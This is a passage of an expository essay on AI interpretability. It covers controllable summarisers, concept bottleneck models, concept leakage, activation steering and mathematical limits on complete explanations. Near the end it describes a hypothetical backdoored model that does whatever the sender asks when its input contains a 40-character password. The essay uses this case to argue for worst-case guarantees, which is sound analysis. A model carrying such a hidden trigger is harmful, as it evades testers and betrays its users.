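Gehrmann and colleagues built a summariser to demonstrate their method. Many summarising networks produce each word either by copying it from the article or by generating it from their own vocabulary. In this summariser, every word in the article has a tag, and the model can copy a word only if its tag is 1. A network predicts the tags, which serve as the hook that lets users control the model. When a user deselects a sentence, the tags of all its words are set to 0.

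In an example of the system in use, an imaginary user called Anna is summarising an article about water on Mars. She asks the model for three sentences, then for a fourth, which she dislikes and deletes. The display shows which sentence in the article most influenced the fourth, so she deselects it and gets a suggestion she prefers. Later she types "the water is", lets the model finish the sentence and corrects the tense of the verb. Her final summary has six sentences, and the display shows which parts of the article they cover.

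Gehrmann reports that adding the tags raised the summaries' scores by about two points on ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with one written by a person. He warns that ROUGE favours longer summaries, so the gain is modest evidence of quality. It still suggests that a hook need not reduce performance, at least when it matches a step that people take. Human writers tend to decide what is important before they paraphrase it, and the tags add this step to the model.

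Anna has less control than the display suggests. Deselecting a sentence stops the model from copying its words, but the model still processes the sentence and can generate the same words from its vocabulary. A journalist who deselects an unverified accusation therefore still has to read the summary to be certain that the accusation isn't in it.

The display of what a summary used is also less direct than the backward calculation in the formula, because it comes from a separate model that the researchers trained. That model can also analyse sentences that Anna wrote herself, which is an advantage. But it estimates which parts of the article a summary covers, and can't show how the summariser chose its words. The first version was accurate but revealed little of use to people, and the researchers replaced it with one that matched human intuition, which made the display more plausible but not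 necessarily more faithful.

Gehrmann and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not suit tasks with huge amounts of data, because a person must attend to each output. They used a single hook because more hooks make a model harder to train, may harm its performance and might overwhelm the user. They also worry that such an interface could bias people by guiding them towards what the model has learned. Anna's story shows that the interactions are possible, but it is not a study of real users and cannot show whether people write better summaries this way.

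### Hooks whose meaning the model learns

*GenNI* (Strobelt, Kinley et al., 2021) lets people set hooks once and apply them to many outputs. The system writes descriptions from tables of data. Before each word, the model chooses a control state from a small set, such as the letters A to Z, and that state influences the word. During training, the model learns what each state stands for, with some encouragement to match the states to the table's columns.

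A user therefore has to discover what the states do. In the researchers' example, Alice is building a chatbot and wants it to mention only a restaurant's name, cuisine and type of establishment, but by default the model also describes the location. She writes the sentence she wants, "the phoenix is a french pub", and the system works out which control states would most likely have produced it. With 26 possible states, a 20-word sentence has more than 10²⁸ possible sequences of states, too many for the exact calculation in the earlier example. The system instead approximates the answer with a network trained together with the rest of the model.

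Alice then applies the same sequence of states to other restaurants. The table for one of them, Strada, lists no cuisine. The model writes the name twice and makes up a cuisine, because her sequence requires a two-word name and a type of food. She fixes the rule by allowing names of any length and making the cuisine optional. Hooks in general carry this danger, because a user who forces an intermediate decision can cause an error that the model might not have made otherwise. To address this, GenNI shows a rule's effect on many inputs before anyone uses it.

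Even a well-chosen rule leaves the model some freedom. It restricts the sequence of states, and each state can still produce many different words.

### Concept bottleneck models

The summariser's second network receives the whole article as well as the hook. In a concept bottleneck model, the first network predicts concepts that people have named in advance, such as "bone spurs", and the second predicts the answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea. To build such a model, developers resize a layer of an ordinary network so that it has one neuron for each concept, and train each neuron to match labels that people have supplied.

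Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, the model graded the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists use to grade it. In the other, it identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. They trained the bottleneck in three ways. The second network learns from the true concepts in the independent version, and from the first network's predictions of them in the sequential version. In the joint version, the two networks learn together, so the first can adjust its concepts if that improves the final answer.

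| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where radiologists largely define the grade by these same concepts. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. It also gave some protection against irrelevant patterns. When the researchers moved each species to a different kind of background after training, the standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%.

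The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept and get a new answer. This is most useful when the concept is easier to judge than the answer, as when a birdwatcher can see that a wing is red but doesn't know the species. In the X-ray task, replacing two predicted concepts with their true values reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird identification also improved substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of attributes.

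A program supplied these corrections from the dataset, so the experiment did not test whether radiologists would notice a wrong concept and enter the right one. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they rest on the assumption that experts never misjudge an attribute. Expecting the full gain in a hospital would be rash, because in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations did not keep a biased model from misleading clinicians.

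One of the X-ray models got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues gave it the true concepts. They had trained it to put far more weight on the final answer than on the concepts, so its neurons no longer matched the concepts they were named after. Replacing the small second network with a simple weighted sum, which is easier to read, left accuracy before correction similar but made corrections less effective. The researchers could not explain why. They conclude that a model's accuracy on concepts and answers is not enough to predict how well it will respond to corrections.

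A correction also changes only the model's calculation. If a doctor sets "swelling" to absent, she learns how the predicted grade would change, but not whether treating the swelling would help the knee.

### Information that leaks through the concepts

A bottleneck can carry information that is not among its named concepts, because most of these models pass on a number for each concept instead of a plain yes or no. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. During training, the model may learn to encode this in the concepts it does have, for instance by giving "aggressive" a value of 0.93 when there are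 signs of spread and 0.85 when there are none. A doctor would read both as yes, but the second network can treat them differently. If she corrects the value, she also changes the hidden information about spread, and the recommendation may shift for a reason unrelated to what she meant to correct.

Parisini and colleagues define leakage with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. Information about the answer has leaked if the model's value for a concept shares more mutual information with the answer than the true concept does. The value can also leak information about other concepts. In a small artificial test, the answer was yes if either of two concepts was true. When the researchers trained a model with little weight on getting the concepts right, its value for the first concept followed the answer more closely than it followed the concept.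 Their leakage scores were also better than earlier measures at predicting how models would respond to corrections.

Leakage is easy to miss because it does not directly harm performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. In its example, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses that name to classify a person as male. A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores for four designs, each trained once. One scored almost zero because it predicted the answer from the image and bypassed its concepts, so nothing leaked through them.

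Developers can prevent leakage by training the two networks independently and rounding every concept to yes or no before passing it on, but this makes the model less accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless the missing information gets through some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore calls some leakage benign, and argues that a model can stay accurate and still respond to corrections if developers also train it to answer well when a person has set all the concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalises excess information during training. In its simulated corrections, accuracy rose steadily with each further group of concepts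 corrected.

The disagreement is partly about what people want from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga grants that someone who inspects a leaky model's concepts can't fully reconstruct its reasoning, but replies that incomplete concepts never fully explain a prediction, whether they leak or not. That seems too broad, because if a model passes on only yes or no for each concept and has no bypass, the concepts determine its answer, even when a missing concept makes that answer wrong. A doctor can see that such a model took no account of whether the cancer had spread. With benign leakage, she may get a better recommendation and still be able to correct it, but she can't tell from the concepts what it is based on.

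### Editing a model that has no hooks

Koh and colleagues doubted that people could make such corrections in an ordinary network. Researchers can train a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from another network's activations. But they wrote that even if a probe predicts "bone spur" accurately, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only that concept changes.

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets users correct a network's concepts even if the developer did not plan for this when designing the network. The method first trains a probe to predict concepts from the network's activations, using a small set of examples with labelled concepts. When a user corrects a concept, a program searches for new activations that stay as close as possible to the original ones but from which the probe predicts the corrected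 value. A setting called λ determines how much weight the search gives to matching the corrected value. The rest of the network then computes a new answer from the edited activations.

Correcting concepts worked on some ordinary networks, which had received no special preparation. In a test with photographs of animals, it improved an ordinary network's predictions. On artificial data where the listed concepts left out part of what determined the answer, ordinary networks did better than concept bottleneck models. This fits Espinosa Zarlenga's point about incomplete lists, since an ordinary network can use information the list omits.

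Correcting concepts in an ordinary network did not help with chest X-rays. The model had to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and the concepts were 13 labels from radiologists' reports, such as fracture. The probe was not obviously at fault, because its AUC for the concepts was 0.743, almost the same as the 0.744 of a concept bottleneck model, though the probe did worse on another measure. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network may not have relied much on these concepts, which would explain why changing them made little difference to its answers even though the probe could detect them.

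They then trained the network further to give better answers after corrections, adjusting only the layers after the edited activations so that the probe's input stayed the same. Corrections now improved the predictions, and by more than in the concept bottleneck model. The final answers were better even without corrections, with an AUC of 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original network and 0.765 for the bottleneck model. Developers can thus add something very like a hook to a finished model, and it may work better than one built in from the start.

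These experiments don't fully resolve Koh and colleagues' doubt, because they measure whether true concepts improve the answer on average. An edit could pass that test and still disturb other information in the activations, much as correcting a leaky concept does.

### Steering a language model

Steering also changes activations, but it usually doesn't require a separate search for each input. The user adds a vector (a list of numbers) to a language model's activations while the model writes. One common way to find the vector is to run the model on two sets of texts that differ in some property and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. Suppose two neurons average 2 and 1 on formal texts, and 1 and 3 on informal ones. Subtracting the informal averages from the formal ones gives 1 and −2. If the neurons are at 0 and 4 while the model is writing, adding the vector moves them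 to 1 and 2, which should make the text more formal. The user can multiply the vector by a larger or smaller number to adjust the size of the change in activations.

This works without anyone designing a "formality" hook. But the vector contains every average difference between the two sets of texts, so if the formal texts were also about law, it may push the model towards legal subjects too. It also applies the same push whether or not the text was already formal, whereas Laguna and colleagues' method looks for the smallest change that gives the desired reading in each case.

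The chest X-ray results are also a reason for caution about steering, since they suggest that a property can be readable in the activations without having much influence on the output. This evidence is indirect, because a classifier gives a single answer that researchers can mark right or wrong. With a steered language model, they would have to check that the intended property changed, that the text still made sense and that the model still did what the user had asked. Auditors can also steer a model to test its behavior before release, but steering that is informative in a test may be too crude for routine corrections.

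### Asking the model to change its answer

Most people who want a language model to do something differently tell it to. Anna could now ask a chatbot to leave out the polar ice and put the verb in the past tense, although nobody built a hook for either. This seriously challenges Gehrmann's claim that people can collaborate with a model only through actions its developer designed. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, but they don't foresee each one.

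People may also care less about a model's intermediate decisions than the argument assumes. In *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) reviewed 70 papers and found five ways in which people write with a model's help: guiding its output, choosing among several outputs, editing a finished draft, editing while the model updates the rest, and writing for themselves while taking suggestions. They class both the 2019 summariser and GenNI as guiding output. They also asked 16 people to try mock-ups of all five, using text the researchers had prepared instead of a model's output. Most participants wanted at least to proofread the summary or have the final say. Neither requires a hook, and neither does Gehrmann's own safeguard of letting a person overrule the output.

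Overruling the output is enough when the user can judge the answer directly. It is little help to a doctor who can see that the model has mistaken a shadow for a fracture but doesn't know how the diagnosis should change. She could tell a chatbot about the shadow, but her message would only change the input x in the formula, and the network would still determine its effect. By contrast, the rule against copying applies every time Anna deselects a sentence in the summariser. A conversation allows far more kinds of correction than a hook does, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them will work. If the doctor asks whether the model has taken the shadow into account, the reply is another output, which may be plausible without being faithful.

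Some language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. If users could edit that text, they could influence the answer, provided the answer depended on the text.

### The part of the argument that survives

People can correct a model's reasoning even when its developer didn't build in a way to do so. Laguna and colleagues corrected concepts in networks that had no such feature, but their method requires access to the activations. A hospital that sends X-rays to a company's server and receives only a diagnosis can't train a probe or edit anything. This limit comes from how the company sells the model, and the company could remove it without redesigning the network.

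A person can dependably correct one step in a model's reasoning only if the answer depends on that step and the value she sets means the same thing in the model's calculation as it does to her. Ordinary training does not ensure either condition. Developers can work towards both through the model's design or further training, and sometimes an ordinary network responds well enough, as with the animal photographs. Building in a neuron for every concept does not guarantee that corrections will help. Koh and colleagues' model with mismatched concepts had such neurons and still got worse when it was given the correct values.

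Design also imposes a limit that better training can't remove. Someone has to decide which concepts a user can correct, but the pneumonia researchers worried about patterns nobody had thought to look for. A list of hundreds of concepts would be less likely to miss an important one, but few clinicians would have time to check them all.

Before buying a model that displays its findings and lets doctors correct them, a hospital should ask how much the corrections improve the diagnosis, and whether real doctors or a program made the corrections when the model was tested. The hospital can't learn either of these from the accuracy of the displayed findings.

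## Do mathematical results rule out a complete and readable explanation?

A printout of a network's code and parameters is a complete account of it that nobody can understand. Several researchers have tried to prove that no account can be both complete and readable. If they are right, we will never fully understand some systems, however good our methods become. How much that matters for safe use depends on what each proof rules out.

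### Measuring complexity and performance

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of characters is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string that repeats "01" a million times is two million characters long, but one line of code can print it. The shortest program for a record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has to contain more or less the whole record. The length depends on the programming language, but switching between any two languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so it is more useful in proofs than for measurement.

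The *conditional* complexity of an answer y given a question x, written C(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that produces y when it receives x as input. If the question contains a long poem and asks for a copy, the conditional complexity of the right answer is tiny.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. It is one divided by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. If that probability was 1/8, the perplexity is 8, and its logarithm to base 2 is 3 bits. If the probability was 1, the log perplexity is zero. Researchers often average perplexity over the tokens of a text, but the proof below uses the probability of the whole answer.

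### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions conflict: the environment is complex, the model performs well in it, people can read the explanation of the model, and the explanation is completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to recover the probability of every possible output, to any precision. This is a strict form of behavioural faithfulness and does not require explanatory faithfulness.

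Readability is hard to define mathematically, so Suzuki and Wang instead use shortness, which every readable explanation must have. A person reading English day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year. A small language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits, or 14 years of reading. The argument still applies to a long but repetitive explanation, because a short one could replace it.

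Their inequality, with lengths in bits, is:

log₂(1/Q(y|x)) + E + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer y given the question x, so the first term is the log perplexity. E is the length of a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to x. The constant c is the same for every model, question and answer. The inequality means that the sum of the log perplexity and the explanation's length cannot be much smaller than the complexity of the answer. Suppose the correct answer has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the model's log perplexity is 200 bits. If we ignore the constant, the explanation must be at least about 780 bits long, because the logarithmic term contributes roughly 20 bits.

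The proof turns an explanation into a program that prints the answer. A completely faithful explanation lets a computer work out how likely each answer is. The computer can then give every answer a code, with shorter codes for likelier answers. If four answers have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, their codes could be 0, 10, 110 and 111. An answer with a probability of 1/8 has a code of three bits, which is exactly its log perplexity. In general, the code is at most a few bits longer than the answer's log perplexity.

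The explanation, the code for the correct answer and a fixed decoding program together form a program that prints the correct answer, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program. The constant covers the length of the decoder, and the logarithmic term covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends. If the model predicts well, the code is short, so the explanation must contain the rest of the information.

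Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should give up complete faithfulness in most applications and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter. They also want regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. The exception is a task that a simpler model can do well enough, because people may be able to explain that model completely.

### How much the inequality demands

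The inequality is much weaker than this conclusion suggests when outputs are short. A program can print any answer by containing it, so an answer's complexity can't be much greater than its length. If a bank's model answers only yes or no, its output is one bit, and the inequality puts no real restriction on the explanation, even if the model has billions of parameters and nobody understands it. If a chatbot writes a 500-word reply, the inequality can't require an explanation of that reply to be much longer than 500 words, which takes a few minutes to read.

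Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single question. This lower bound is still only the length of the longest answer. They also note that one can count the activations as part of the output. This makes the output enormous and could make the bound large, but few people want an explanation that reproduces every activation.

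Applying the same proof to a list of questions strengthens the result. Suppose a model has learned a million unrelated six-digit codes and recalls each one with near certainty. Each code carries about 20 bits, so an explanation that covers all of them must be about 20 million bits long. A person could read that in two days without sleep, but it contains over 80 times as much information as the record number of memorised digits of pi. This is the same case as the table of memorised answers. Language models store many unrelated facts, so the argument probably rules out a short, complete explanation of any large language model.

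Even then, a long explanation might be readable if it had a good index. A telephone directory is far too long to remember, but people use it easily because they need only one entry at a time. Suzuki and Wang's result would rule out holding the whole explanation in mind, but not looking up the part relevant to a decision.

In an appendix, Suzuki and Wang acknowledge a further weakness. Countless poems would satisfy a request for a poem about the sea, so even an ideal model gives any particular one a minute probability. Its log perplexity is therefore large and may account for all of the poem's complexity, in which case the inequality holds even when no explanation is given. The inequality requires a long explanation only when the correct answers are complex and the model can still predict them. To show that this can happen, Suzuki and Wang construct an environment with a single correct answer,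 a long string without any pattern.

A complicated environment does not always force a model to be complicated. Suzuki and Wang prove this themselves by starting with a simple rule for how likely each output is and moving a tiny amount of probability to a very complex string. Any exact description of the new rule has to describe that string, but a model that follows the old rule performs almost perfectly and has a short, completely faithful explanation. They therefore measure the complexity of the answers rather than that of the rule that generates them. They admit that the complexity of a real environment is practically impossible to calculate, but they think it is high because nobody managed to generate good text until large language models arrived.

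The inequality therefore rules out a short account that gives complete understanding of models that reliably reproduce a lot of information with no simpler source. It doesn't apply to sufficient understanding, and an argument that no readable account of a yes-or-no classifier is possible would need a different basis.

### Simpler explanations must fail somewhere

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a result that does apply to short outputs. Its "complexity gap theorem" treats a model and its explanation as functions from inputs to outputs. If the shortest program for the explanation is significantly shorter than the shortest program for the model, the two must disagree on at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation's shortest program would also compute the model's function, so the model's shortest program could not be longer.

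ARC's ten-parameter network illustrates what the theorem implies. Describing the trained network as picking the smaller of two numbers leaves out its rare mistakes, and an explanation that also predicts them has to include details of the weights.

The theorem compares the explanation with the shortest program for the model's function, and that program may be far smaller than the network. If someone added a billion inactive neurons to the hand-set network, the same one-sentence explanation would still be complete. Gradient descent might also produce a huge network that computes something fairly simple. In general, nobody can tell whether it has, because nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program.

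We also can't tell from the theorem how many inputs an explanation gets wrong, or which ones. Rao tries to say more about functions whose output cannot change faster than some fixed rate. One way to explain such a function is to divide the range of every input characteristic into intervals and list one output for each combination. With ten intervals per characteristic, two characteristics require 100 entries, ten require 10 billion, and the 46 in the pneumonia data would require 10^46. A table that large may be sufficient without being necessary for a given model. Rao tries to prove that it is necessary, but his proof fails as stated, because a function that always returns the same number meets his condition and needs only one entry. He also notes that real data usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, which could make explanations much shorter.

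Rao concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once. This is a good reason for regulators not to demand a simple copy of a complex model that matches the original in every case. Requiring a bank to tell an applicant which debt counted against her is a much smaller demand.

The complexity gap theorem rules out complete understanding of any model whose shortest program is too long to read. It does not rule out an explanation that is right on 99.99% of inputs, which may be enough for some uses but dangerously inadequate for others.

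### What feature attribution cannot tell people

Some limits apply to particular methods. Feature attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to a prediction. In popular versions such as SHAP, the scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that methods of this kind can fail to beat random guessing on some basic questions about how a model behaves.

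A credit model with one characteristic shows how this can happen. Suppose it gives a score of 80 to people with no debt and 60 to an applicant who owes £10,000. With no debt as the reference, the contribution of her debt must be −20, because no other characteristic can account for the difference. If the score falls steadily as debt rises, paying off £1,000 would raise her score. If the score instead drops to 50 at £8,000 and then climbs back to 60 at £10,000, the same repayment would lower it. The attribution is −20 in both cases, so she couldn't tell from it whether the repayment would help.

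Suzuki and Wang observe that this result applies only to feature attribution, not to explanations in general. But it does undermine sufficient understanding when people rely on these numbers for information they don't contain. There is often an easy remedy, which in the bank's case is to rerun the model with a debt of £9,000 and look at the score.

### The cost of finding an explanation

A short explanation may exist but take too much computation to find. One common kind of explanation is a *sufficient reason*, a set of input characteristics that fixes the prediction whatever the other characteristics are. If a bank refuses everyone who has a low income and an unpaid debt, those two facts are a sufficient reason for refusing an applicant who has both. People usually want the smallest such set. The 46 characteristics of the pneumonia patients form about 70 trillion possible sets, and checking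 even one may mean trying many combinations of values for the remaining characteristics.

There may be better methods than trying every set, but there are reasons to doubt that any of them is always fast. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites a 2020 proof by Barceló and colleagues that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for decision trees and harder still for neural networks. A problem is NP-hard if a method that always solved it quickly could also be used to quickly solve a vast family of other problems for which nobody has found such a method. Most computer scientists think that none exists. The problem is hard even for decision trees, which many people regard as the standard example of a readable model, so being able to follow every step of a model does not make every question about it easy to answer.

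*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to find circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers claim carry out particular tasks. Even a network of 100 neurons has more than 10³⁰ subsets that could be a circuit. The paper proves that many versions of the search are NP-hard or worse, and that some remain so even when the network is shallow or an approximate answer will do. It also identifies more modest questions about circuits that a computer can answer efficiently.

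Small changes to the question can make it much easier or harder to answer. Bassan and colleagues relax the definition so that the chosen characteristics only need to preserve the prediction with some minimum probability. For a single prediction, finding a set from which nothing more can be removed is then NP-hard, even for decision trees. But they prove that the corresponding problem for a model's predictions in general can be solved quickly for any model, including a neural network, as long as the calculation uses a fixed dataset.

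The difference arises because learning one more characteristic can lower the probability of a decision as well as raise it. Suppose a bank approves everyone except people who have a loan and no job. Half of all applicants have a loan and, independently, half have a job. Ann has both, so the bank approves her. With nothing known about an applicant, the probability of approval is 75%. If we fix only the fact that Ann has a loan, it falls to 50%, and if we also fix the fact that she has a job, it rises to 100%. A program that adds or removes one characteristic at a time can't rely on these probabilities, because a step that makes the probability worse may still lead to the answer.

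When the calculation averages over all applicants, matching on more characteristics never lowers the average. For example, the chance that the bank treats two random applicants alike is 62.5%, and it rises to 75% if they match on whether they have a loan. A program can therefore start with all the characteristics and discard any it doesn't need, one by one.

The fast method finds characteristics that usually determine a model's predictions in one set of data. It does not show how the model combines them, and it is of very little use to an individual applicant.

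These results show that no fast procedure can find the smallest reason or circuit in every network, assuming, as is usual, that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution. They don't rule out any level of understanding of a particular network. NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and programs routinely solve large NP-hard problems in scheduling and chip design because the cases they meet have structure they can exploit. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks have similar structure.

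### Several explanations for one network

An explanation can fit a network's answers without correctly describing how the network reaches them. Suppose a network must answer yes when exactly one of two statements is true. It could check that at least one is true and then rule out the case where both are. Or it could check whether the first is true without the second, check whether the second is true without the first, and answer yes if either holds. As with the two accounts of the hand-set network, only the activations could show which method the network uses.

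In practice, the activations may not show which explanation is correct either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search systematically for possible explanations, using logical functions of this sort. They found different circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour, and different algorithms that each fitted its internal workings.

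Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine a common test of such explanations in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a translation between its variables and the network's activations. She then uses the translation to change a variable inside the network and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any network passes the test for any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. They also obtained perfect scores with language models that had random parameters and could not do the task.

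This happens because a sufficiently complicated translation can perform the algorithm's computation itself. If each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, a large enough table can match each pattern to the values the algorithm requires. Researchers can prevent this by allowing only simple translations, such as weighted sums, so that an explanation can fail the test. But the test will then also reject a correct explanation if the network stores its variables in a more complicated form, and nobody knows beforehand which form it uses.

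Complete understanding concerns only a network's outputs, so several incompatible accounts could each provide it. These results cast doubt on explanatory faithfulness, meaning whether an account describes how the network actually produces those outputs. That doubt matters to an engineer who wants to repair the network, because two accounts that agree on every output may disagree about which neuron to change. It may not matter to someone who only needs to know whether the network gives the right answer.

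### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) makes a bolder claim than any of these theorems. Cheng defines a full explanation of a large language model as a set of readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules exist and that the valuable abilities are exactly those that rules can't capture.

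The history shows only that the rules people managed to write were inadequate, which leaves open whether some other set would work. A language model's code and parameters already form a complete set of rules, each easy to read on its own. Cheng would therefore need to show that no *short* set of rules could do what a language model does, which is close to the conclusion he set out to prove. Suzuki and Wang's work gives him some support, limited by the weaknesses of their inequality.

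A model's valuable abilities may have a readable explanation even if the whole model does not. A calculator's ability to divide is valuable, and people understand it completely. ARC's hand-built network, which its makers understood, was more accurate than the trained one they could not explain. Both examples are simple, but they refute the claim that the valuable abilities are precisely the unreadable ones.

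Cheng also argues that language can never capture what a network does, because people think in separate concepts while a network's variables all influence each other continuously. But mathematicians routinely describe continuous systems, such as the motion of the planets, with finite formulas. Computers also store numbers with finite precision, so a network is not truly continuous. Human concepts may well not match a network's, but researchers would have to show this by examining networks.

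Two of Cheng's shorter arguments are no stronger. He cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that a language model can't explain itself, but the theorem concerns what a formal system can prove, and programs that print their own complete code have existed for decades. He also objects that if a larger system explained the model, the larger system would then need explaining too. But people can check a proof found by a computer without knowing how the computer found it. Cheng grants that local, approximate findings about networks have real scientific and safety value, so his argument applies only to complete understanding.

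Cheng mentions a related argument by Stephen Wolfram, which relies on computationally irreducible processes, meaning those whose results nobody can find substantially faster than by running through the steps. According to Cheng, Wolfram argues that machine learning would lose the power of such processes if developers restricted it to what people can understand.

Irreducibility is about how long a computation takes, whereas Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of a program. For example, the full description of SHA-256, a procedure that computers use to give any file a "fingerprint", takes only a few pages, and a patient person could carry out every step. Yet no one knows a faster way to find a file's fingerprint than doing the calculation. So an irreducible process can have a complete and readable description, even though there is no shortcut to each result. Suzuki and Wang leave running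 time to future work, but they note that it may matter because current models use the same parameters many times over.

It is also unclear how much of what networks do is irreducible. Training finds regularities in data, and a regularity is a kind of shortcut. It would be surprising if training produced a network whose useful work allowed no shortcuts at all, though some steps in long calculations may allow none. Wolfram's argument gives a reason to doubt that people could predict everything a powerful model does in their heads, but it doesn't show that they can't understand the model well enough to use it.

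### Explaining a function and explaining one of its properties

Most of the impossibility results in this area concern the whole function a model computes, rather than individual properties of it. We can know that a property holds for every input without being able to predict any output. For example, a SHA-256 fingerprint is always 256 bits long, although nobody can guess what those bits will be. Rao defines an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, so his theorem does not apply to a statement about one property, such as "the model ignores the patient's postcode".

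Suppose a hospital uses an extremely complicated network to recommend doses of a drug, and the last step replaces any recommendation above 10 milligrams with 10. By the complexity gap theorem, every simple imitation of the network is wrong for some patient. We can still prove that the system will never recommend 11 milligrams, because the last step would reduce that dose to 10. The decision about the pneumonia model also depended on a property of the model, namely whether asthma lowered the predicted risk.

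Some properties of a model are hard to establish. The bank might want to know the smallest number of characteristics that would have to change for an applicant to get her loan. Bassan and colleagues report that this is easy to calculate for a decision tree but NP-hard for a neural network. It is harder still to establish that a model never helps anyone build a weapon, because someone first has to define what counts as help. The dose limit is easy to prove because an engineer built it in, but most of the properties that people worry about aren't built in, so we can't expect to prove them in one sentence.

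A defender of interpretability may also say that the theorems concern worst cases and that an explanation which is nearly always right is good enough. That is reasonable when failures are rare, independent and do little harm, but not when an attacker is looking for them, because the attacker needs only one. A model might behave well unless its input contains a password of 40 random characters, in which case it does whatever the sender asks. The password adds only about 280 bits to the model's complexity. An explanation that leaves it out is slightly simpler than the model and correct on every input that a tester is likely to try. The complexity gap theorem correctly implies that such an explanation could fail on some input.

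### Can researchers limit the damage from what they leave out?

If every simple explanation of a complex model omits something, the next best thing would be a guarantee that the omitted detail can have only a small effect. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research agenda aimed at such a guarantee. The agenda borrows from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to decide which details of a system they can ignore.

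Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. To justify such a simplification, they average over the finest details and adjust the remaining quantities so that the theory still predicts large-scale measurements correctly. They repeat this at coarser and coarser scales. They call quantities whose influence grows with each step "relevant" and those whose influence shrinks "irrelevant". When the fine and coarse levels separate cleanly, physicists can drop the irrelevant quantities and still make accurate predictions.

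Greenspan and colleagues hope to do the same with the internals of a network. Physicists usually know what scale means, because they can measure distance or energy, but its meaning in a network is less obvious. In a language model, it could relate to how long information stays useful, since the topic of a text lasts for pages and a point of grammar for a few words. Image generators that work by removing noise have a more natural scale, because they settle the overall composition before the texture. Existing tools may also reveal levels of detail. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features. When researchers make it larger, a feature for "scientist" can split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

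A guarantee of this kind would be compatible with the complexity gap theorem, which requires a simple explanation to be wrong somewhere but does not require the error to be large. If the explanation predicted a dose of at most 9 milligrams and the neglected details could never change the dose by more than 0.1, the hospital would know that the dose stayed below 9.2 without needing to understand the system completely. The guarantee would help less with a yes-or-no output, where any error reverses the answer, unless researchers could show that the score behind the answer was never close to the threshold.

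So far this is a plan, and Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks meet the strict conditions of the physical theory. They describe the goal as guarantees "or at least diagnostics" for when people can ignore fine detail. They expect that the right notion of scale will have to be discovered, and that it may combine several that researchers can measure today.

The hardest test would be the model with the password, because 40 characters can change everything it does, whereas no single molecule can noticeably change the pressure of a gas. A sound method could not certify the password as irrelevant. It would have to either find the mechanism that responds to the password or report that it can give no guarantee. In the second case, a developer would at least know not to rely on the simple explanation.

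## How much of a trained network can be explained afterwards?

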